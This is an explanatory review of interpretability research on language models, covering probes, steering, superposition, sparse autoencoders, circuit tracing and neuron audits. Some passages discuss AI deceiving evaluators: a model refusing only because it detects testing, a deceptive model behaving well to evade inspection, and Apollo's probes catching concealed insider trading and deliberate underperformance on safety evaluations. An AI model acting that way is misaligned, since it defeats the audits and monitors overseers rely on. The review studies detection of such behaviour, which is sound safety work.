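# Interpretability research: understanding the internals of neural networks as a route to AI safety

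## What interpretability research is and how it could make AI safer

Interpretability research studies why AI systems behave as they do by examining the computations inside them. Most of it now concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out a network's computation in detail. Companies, nonprofits and universities all take part in the research. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard and MIT, among others. Interpretability might make AI safer by letting developers find a dangerous tendency inside a model before it shows up in the model's behavior.

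### How a language model computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total for each token the residual stream.

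Every layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"). Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and the output of one head for token i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · M · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream of token j, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives to token j, which can be token i itself or any earlier token. The matrix M determines what the head copies and where in the stream it puts the result. In "The film was dull, so I walked out of it", a head could carry information about "film" forward to "it". Elhage and colleagues stress that A and M are separable, so researchers can study which tokens a head attends to separately from what it copies.

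The MLP part works on one token at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has entries. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation, which determines how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream. Researchers also use "activation" for any number or list of numbers the network computes internally while processing an input, including the residual stream.

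*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) condenses all this into two formulas, which in simplified notation are

hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + aₙ + mₙ

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

The first equation gives the residual stream h after layer n as the sum of the previous stream, the attention output a and the MLP output m. The second applies after the last layer, when the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix U to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program uses the probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and starts again. A transformer with no layers could learn only which tokens tend to follow a given token, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so more complex predictions depend on what the layers add to the stream.

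The developer can inspect all of this arithmetic by printing every weight (the numbers in the matrices) and logging every activation. But the developer has no description of the procedure that the weights encode, because no programmer wrote it. Training produced the weights through a very long series of small adjustments, each meant to improve the model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues compare working out the procedure to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code.

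Developers test how their models behave, but these tests show what a model does, not why. Suppose two models refuse to help with a cyberattack, one because it would refuse any such request and the other because it detected that it was being tested. Their transcripts could be identical. Tests also miss some capabilities. Elhage and colleagues note that people routinely discover new ones, including harmful ones, years after a model is trained.

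### Interpretability among the approaches to AI safety

In 2023 Benjamin Hilton reviewed technical AI safety research as a career for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on work with social impact. His review, *AI safety technical research*, describes interpretability as the attempt to find out what causes an AI system's behaviour and explain it in terms people can understand. It gives three studies as examples. One examined how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learns chess. Another searched for "latent knowledge" in language models without supervision. The third, "Zoom In" by Chris Olah and colleagues, introduced the study of circuits, the connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

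Interpretability is fourth in Hilton's list of eight approaches, after learning from human feedback, threat modelling, and work on controlling AI systems that may be unsafe. The list is unranked, and Hilton presents it as only a sample. He also warns that people in the field "strongly disagree on what will or won't work", and that some think certain strategies would increase the danger.

The field was small in 2022. 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people worked that year on all technical approaches to reducing existential risk from AI, including interpretability, with a 90% confidence range of 76 to 536 full-time equivalents.

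### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

Much interpretability work starts by looking for information in a network's activations. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one chosen property. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but later layers may not use it. To test whether they do, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

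Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did this for one property, whether a text is positive or negative. They gave small models template film reviews containing adjectives such as "incredible" or "horrible". In the simplest method, they averaged the residual stream over the positive adjectives and subtracted the average over the negative ones. The difference is a direction, d, pointing from negative to positive, and the component of any activation along d serves as a sentiment score. Four other methods gave similar directions. With d scaled to length one, three standard interventions on an activation h are easy to write down.

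*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution to see how the output changes. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it: h′ = h − (h·d)d. Tigges and colleagues did this at every token and every layer of Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, using film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

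*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The two prompts differ only in the property of interest, as with "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". If g is the activation from the other run, patching along the direction gives h′ = h + (g·d − h·d)d, which changes only the sentiment score. In 460 pairs of phrases from real reviews, patching a single layer of the smaller Pythia-1.4B flipped the model's answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. Unlike ablation, patching substitutes a score that the model produced for a comparable text, which is an advantage.

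*Steering* adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction, h′ = h + c·d, as the model generates text. Tigges and colleagues had a model continue a review that began with warm praise. The more of the sentiment direction they subtracted, the more negative the continuations became, while the text stayed fairly coherent. They were wary of relying on this evidence alone, because steering can push activations outside their normal range. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it.

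The results depended a good deal on which direction the researchers used. The ablation and patching figures come from one they had optimised to change the model's output. When they patched real reviews along the direction that a probe had learned, only 16.8% of answers flipped. The best direction for reading a property may therefore be a poor one for controlling it. But optimised directions can overfit to a particular dataset, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge.

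A newer experiment shows that even an accurate probe can be a poor guide to which information a model uses. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen models. Probes restricted to these directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 89% and 91% accuracy. Removing the directions altogether lowered the models' own accuracy on the same task by 9 to 10 percentage points, compared with less than one point for random directions. But the emotion directions accounted for far more of the activation, so removing them was also a much bigger disturbance. When Khan and colleagues scaled the removals to equal size, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random ones. On film reviews, the extra loss was under one point and not statistically reliable.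 The scaled-down test removed only part of the emotional component, so it does not prove that the models ignore the rest.

### Four ways it could help

Hilton's review cites two overviews from 2022 of how understanding neural networks could make AI safer. Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. Some are technical and others social, such as making it easier for rival developers to trust each other. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, arranged the technical problems by difficulty in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. The four technical uses that matter most here are auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, explaining an incident afterwards, and predicting what it will learn from training.

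In an audit, the developer searches a finished model for signs of misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with the developer's own, and releases it only if the search gives enough confidence that it is safe. Nanda thought even a partial audit could be worthwhile, since checking random parts of a model might reveal deception. When a small discussion group rated the 19 arguments, it ranked this search for deception second and full auditing third, behind the more general hope that seeing why models give misaligned answers would speed up all other alignment research. Full auditing was also the most controversial of the highly rated ideas. One objection is that an audit doesn't fix the model. A model that passes would have been safe without the check, and if a model fails, the developer must either know how to fix it or persuade competitors not to release a similar one.

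Monitoring continues the search after release, when users put the model in situations that no tester thought of. Sharkey and colleagues count it among the goals of the field. The model already computes its activations for every request, so a probe that reads them adds very little computation. A monitor only has to give a reliable warning, not explain the whole network. But it has to be very accurate, because across millions of conversations even a low rate of false alarms would produce more than people could check.

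After an incident, investigators can rerun the model on the transcript and record its activations. Anthropic faced such a case in 2026. Claude had been told in cybersecurity evaluations that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A model's written reasoning may not settle whether it believed its targets were real, which is partly a question about its internals. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company's September assessment used activation analysis and repeated sampling from the transcripts.

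Prediction is the most ambitious of the four. If researchers knew which data and training settings produce a given trait, they could forecast it, or stop a training run as soon as the trait began to form. Nanda and Hubinger both cite induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences by predicting "B" after "A B … A". These heads develop abruptly early in the training of essentially all transformer language models, so a capability can appear suddenly and for a reason that researchers can identify. Catching misalignment as it begins to form would save the developer the cost of finishing the run, and the model might not yet be capable enough to hide anything.

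These uses require very different degrees of understanding, which Hubinger's tree helps distinguish. Its eight levels differ in how much of the model a tool covers and how well the tool handles training.

| What the tool covers | Inspect the finished model | Understand how training produced it | Train against the tool without breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some parts of the model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
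| Any property, anywhere in a model that is not evading inspection | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| The same, in a model that is evading inspection | Part of level 7 | Level 7 | Level 8 |

Explaining what one attention head does belongs to level 1. Certifying that a model contains no deception anywhere belongs to the bottom row, because a deceptive model would be trying to pass the inspection. The right-hand column concerns how a developer responds when a tool finds a problem. Suppose a tool detects deception and the developer retrains the model until the tool finds none. The deception may be gone, or the model may have changed so that the tool no longer detects it. In 2022 Hubinger judged progress on level 3 to be "essentially nonexistent", but thought that solving alignment would become feasible at level 6. A developer at that level could train away some precondition of deception, such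 as planning far ahead, before any deception arose.

Nanda and Hubinger differ on how hard it would be to catch a model that is already deceptive. Nanda is hopeful because a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from the inside, so it might fool every behavioural test and still be easy to read. Hubinger expects a capable model to have simple ways to avoid detection. It could resolve to behave well until something very strange happens and hardly think about deception in the meantime, just as people can learn to beat a lie detector without knowing how their neurons encode a lie. Others in Nanda's discussion group wanted to use the tools earlier, during training, to steer the model away from deception while it was still too unsophisticated to trick them. Nanda doubted that any tool would stay reliable under that much optimisation pressure.

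## Circuits and superposition in case studies and small models

The uses described so far all require breaking a network into parts that people can understand. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but much of the field gave up on them in the early 2020s. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this was a mistake.

### The claims of "Zoom In"

"Zoom In", the 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. It made three claims that it called speculative. The first is that networks are made of features, which are properties of the input that they represent, often as directions in activation space. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even ones trained on different tasks.

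The evidence came from worked examples. Some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 respond to curves at a particular angle. A neuron in a later layer detects cars, and its incoming weights show that it gets positive input from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part. Other circuits compute simple logic, such as AND or OR, over visual features. Each example is small enough for a reader to check by following the weights.

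Two findings in the same essay were less encouraging. First, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Second, a clear car detector fed into a group of neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing its car feature across the dog neurons, where later layers could retrieve it.

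### Induction heads, step by step

The standard example of a circuit in language models is the one behind induction heads, which continue "A B … A" with "B". Elhage and colleagues worked it out in 2021 in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. If each word is one token, the model can continue "Ottoline Brack opened the door. Ottoline" with "Brack" even if the name never appeared in training, because "Brack" followed "Ottoline" earlier in the text.

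The explanation needs one more detail about attention. For each token, a head computes two vectors, a query and a key. Token i gives a large share of its attention to token j when the query of i matches the key of j. The circuit then works as follows:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" at "Brack" attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity across. The residual stream at "Brack" now also contains the information that the preceding word was "Ottoline".
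2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Ottoline". This query matches the key of any token that followed an earlier "Ottoline", so most of the attention goes to "Brack".
3. The head copies the identity of "Brack" into the stream at the second "Ottoline", which raises the score of "Brack" as the next token.

The second step uses the result of the first, so an ordinary one-layer model can't do this. Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases could not help, and the heads attended where predicted.

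In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested the circuit by intervening on it. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which indicates how well it uses earlier text. Removing attention heads one at a time from small attention-only models showed that almost all of this advantage depended on induction heads. They also changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token, which makes the first step unnecessary. One-layer models then developed the ability too, with the same abrupt improvement during training. This is better evidence than the ablations alone because it confirmed a prediction about what a different network would learn. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Some induction heads in those models also continue looser patterns, such as a sentence followed by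 its translation, which the three steps explain only in outline.

### Superposition in a toy model

Induction heads are attention heads, so researchers could explain them without first understanding polysemantic neurons. MLP layers were harder to explain because they contain such neurons. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing the features as overlapping directions.

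In 2022 a group at Anthropic built a toy model in which superposition appears. Its input x lists the strengths of several features. A matrix W compresses the list into a smaller number of values, h = Wx, and the model then tries to rebuild the original list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a constant added to each output. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The group trained the model to minimise its errors and varied how often the features were active. When features were active most of the time, the model represented only as many features as it had dimensions, but it represented more when they were rarely active. In two dimensions, for instance, it could arrange five features as a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours.

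Suppose every direction in the pentagon has length 1 and b = −0.31 for every feature. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features two steps apart. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its neighbours get 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two get negative numbers, which ReLU turns into zero. The constant b cancels the false signal at the neighbours, but it also weakens the true one. Longer directions, with b adjusted to match, would restore the full strength of 1.

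With two active features, the result depends on which two they are.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are present together, they reinforce each other and the model outputs both correctly. Features 1 and 3 nearly cancel when both are present. Each ends up at 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which becomes zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so its output is 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The model therefore outputs zero for both features that are present and a positive value for one that is absent. Five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way, and making the directions longer does not help.

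Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then only about 2% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, 84% do.

The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that superposition is why neurons in a language model look polysemantic. The experimenters chose the features themselves and trained the model only to store them. If the hypothesis does hold for language models, researchers have to separate the overlapping features before they can study anything else. For this they turned to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to express activations as combinations of a few learned features.

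*Complete or Sparse* (2026), a later theoretical paper, suggests that the best way to encode properties of the world depends heavily on the number of neurons. It assumes that the world consists of distinct properties, few of them present at once, and that activations cannot be negative. Under these assumptions, the best code gives each property its own neuron if there are enough neurons, and otherwise spreads each property over many. Whether a real network has too few neurons for what it represents is an empirical question.

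### Cammarata's reversal

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and the rest of the field had misread the early evidence. He presents this as a working hypothesis. He first disputes the interpretation of the car-and-dog circuit in "Zoom In". If the network had stored the car feature across dog neurons, something in a later layer should retrieve it from that combination. Cammarata found nothing that does, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. He also thinks the cat-and-car neuron has a simpler explanation, which is that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest that summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the essay.

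The essay also reports a new experiment on InceptionV1, whose last layer originally had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that are now standard, and found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition caused polysemantic neurons, neurons in the smaller networks should mix more unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

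This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for InceptionV1, but weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 neurons, and the network sorts images into 1,000 categories, so it may never have been short of neurons in that layer. The smaller versions were legible too, which counts against that explanation, but a language model probably has to represent far more than an image classifier does.

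Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily think these patterns were unrelated.

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and he treats each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two sets of results are based on different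 models, tools and criteria, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons have become.

The 90% depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor would find one job by looking only at its strong activations, but several related jobs by including the weak ones. The count also depends on whether the same idiom in two languages is treated as one thing or two. Using only strong activations, in small samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. He advises against relying on any single score and says he included one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

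Other researchers were divided. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

### Goodfire's tests of neurons

Potts was commenting only on the essay. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports the measurements meant to support it. Curt Tigges, who also led the sentiment study described earlier, wrote the paper with Cammarata and others at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the one large MLP in each layer with many small ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

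Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons the model needs at any one time. They set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, which raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 2.9%. The neurons that mattered were nearly always above the 97th percentile of their own activations or below the 3rd.

The team then traced how earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output, and grouped its strong activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. These connections are a better criterion than similarity among the texts that activate a neuron, because they depend on what the neuron does in the network. The study still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

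Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The team tested the descriptions in three ways, each with its own baseline:

- *Detection.* A second model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison, since almost no random passage mentions Colorado. Passages about neighbouring states would be a harder test.
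- *Simulation.* The second model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers removed the neuron, which made the main model's predictions worse, and then put the estimates in its place. This undid 73% of the damage, measured against the most that any replacement could have undone. The result applies only where the neuron fires strongly.
- *Input synthesis.* A model used the description to write text that would activate the neuron. The baseline was the highest activation in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, and the written texts exceeded it. A description that allows this must capture what drives the neuron most strongly, though it could still omit weaker causes.

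Simulation is the most informative of the three because an estimate will not repair the model's predictions if it is wrong in ways that affect them.

Work outside Goodfire suggests something similar. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from research for Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also for the writer of the Gospel of John. In both cases it promotes the word "John", although its inputs make it look polysemantic. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

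Neurons also compare well with learned features in circuit research. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Arora and colleagues on subject-verb agreement, in which circuits built from raw neurons were about as small and as faithful to the model as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using features that are rarely active. Many of the learned features were copies of individual neurons. The strongest neuron activations explained most of the layer's computation and were about as interpretable as the transcoder's features. But the transcoder also represented many interpretable concepts that had no neuron of their own.

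### How far legible neurons go

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, repeated Goodfire's single-model sparsity measurement on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. The post also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this share to 12%.

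Thus only a small proportion of a large model's neurons are active at once, but that is still far too many for a person to follow. Jacob Hilton (not Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the career review) of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, made a related objection to the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. This doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, since a short label for a neuron explains very little of how the network arrives at an answer. Knowing that a neuron promotes "John", for example, doesn't explain why the model helped with a cyberattack.

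Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott had made a more general case against this kind of research in 2025, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, whose behaviour comes from interactions among very many parts and is hard to reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They also say that the field's promising findings have repeatedly failed to last, citing neurons that respond to several unrelated features as one example. The neuron studies of 2026 weaken that example. They weaken the argument from complexity much less, because it concerns interactions and would apply even if every neuron had a clear label. Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

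The choice of texts is another limitation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), also on LessWrong, argues that an explanation should be judged by how well it works on unfamiliar inputs. It proposes testing the methods on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This matters for safety because average loss can rise only slightly even when errors on a few rare inputs are large, and a dangerous behaviour might appear only on such inputs.

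Legible neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways to have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features don't interfere. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which makes 384 neurons per dimension. Each neuron adds its own vector to the stream, and that many vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. Even if every neuron responded to exactly one feature, their contributions would overlap in the stream, and a probe reading the stream would have to account for that.

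In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) began to test how useful neurons are in practice. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without using labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

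## Sparse autoencoders and probes compared with simpler methods

A model's neurons are available without further training. Sparse autoencoders and probes have to be trained, so they are worth using only if they do better than methods that need less computation. Training a probe takes very little computation, but training a sparse autoencoder for a large model takes a great deal.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

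Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a simple sparse autoencoder (SAE) with two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − c) + bᵢ)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from a constant vector c and a learned dictionary, which holds a direction dᵢ of length one for each feature:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

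Training adjusts w, b, c and d to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared term is the reconstruction error and the sum is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction of x. Nobody specifies in advance which features the SAE should learn.

The penalty can also produce features that the model does not have. Suppose a model represents "red" and "car" along two directions at right angles, and an activation contains 3 units of red and 4 of car. A dictionary with a separate feature for each rebuilds the activation with a penalty of (3 + 4)λ = 7λ. A single "red car" feature pointing along the combined direction rebuilds it just as well with a penalty of √(3² + 4²)λ = 5λ. If red cars are common in the training text, the SAE may therefore learn a feature for them. Newer designs that penalise the number of active features have the same problem,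 because the combined feature replaces two active features with one.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The group studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely and argued that its typical feature was interpretable. In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model claimed to be the bridge.

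These results made SAEs very popular, but it was hard to tell whether a dictionary was right. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of success and found none satisfactory. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, showed that low reconstruction error is not enough to show that a dictionary is right. It tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

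The features also come without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and usually have another language model identify what they have in common. They can then check the label by scoring how well a model can use it to estimate the feature's activation in new passages. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn against just averaging these scores over all features. A few meaningless features that are active on a large share of tokens barely lower the average, even though they appear in almost every text.

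Some feature labels are wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other labels are too vague for a reader to predict what the feature does. A team writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described ten groups of features with similar-looking labels. When the team steered with the features in a group, only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features all appeared from their labels to concern blue.

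### Tracing one answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of active features does not show how one feature leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced these connections with a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all the MLP layers together instead of a single one. They replaced those layers with it to make a "replacement model". For a given prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features and whose edges show how much each feature contributes to another.

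Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contained this path:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital.
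3. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital together promote "Austin".

The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, so the model seemed to combine reasoning with a memorised association.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested the path on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When the team instead suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

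Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs take attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, and they contain uninterpretable "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. An auditor who needs to understand a particular suspicious answer therefore can't count on getting a useful graph.

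### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is far simpler. It takes an activation h and computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Researchers collect examples with and without some property and adjust w and b until p is high for the first group and low for the second. If h has 4,096 entries, there are only 4,097 numbers to learn.

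High accuracy shows that h contains something that correlates with the labels. Later layers may not use it, as in the sentiment experiments, and it may not be the property the researchers had in mind. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. An SAE feature that responded mainly to punctuation classified the texts well, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. An ordinary probe for the same task was also most active on punctuation when the team ran it on other text.

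Two of the studies in Benjamin Hilton's review relied on probes. In one, McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind trained probes to predict human chess concepts, such as material and king safety, from AlphaZero's activations at different layers and stages of training. Many became predictable, although AlphaZero had learned only by playing against itself. The probes showed where and when the information appeared, but not whether AlphaZero used it to choose moves.

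The study of latent knowledge, by Burns and colleagues in 2022, tried to find what a model takes to be true without any labels. They completed each yes-or-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂ that minimise

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The squared sum requires the probabilities to be consistent, and the minimum rules out answering 0.5 every time. On average, the probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

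But consistency alone cannot identify a model's beliefs, because properties other than truth also satisfy this formula. A probe would also have zero loss if it set p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 whenever the question contains the word "banana", and did the reverse otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind proved in 2023 that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking an arbitrary property. When they added random words to the prompts, the probe often detected the added word instead of the truth.

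Probes trained with labels have done better at detecting deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It then tested them in more realistic situations, including ones where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The best probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses.

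That is impressive for such a simple tool, but a 1% false alarm rate is high if deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Apollo concluded that the performance was not yet good enough for a robust defence. Conversations about lying, or fiction with dishonest characters, might well cause more false alarms than the ordinary chat used to set the threshold.

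### Detecting properties with and without SAEs

SAEs could in principle make better probes, because a classifier that uses a handful of meaningful features should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in its training data than one that uses every entry of h. Smith and colleagues tested this in early 2025 on the task of detecting harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B.

They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test set contained jailbreaks that had not appeared in training and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous prompt in capital letters. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

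The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature could fit the training set. Classifiers using about 20 SAE features could, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data. The team had expected the opposite. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap between these classifiers and the linear probe.

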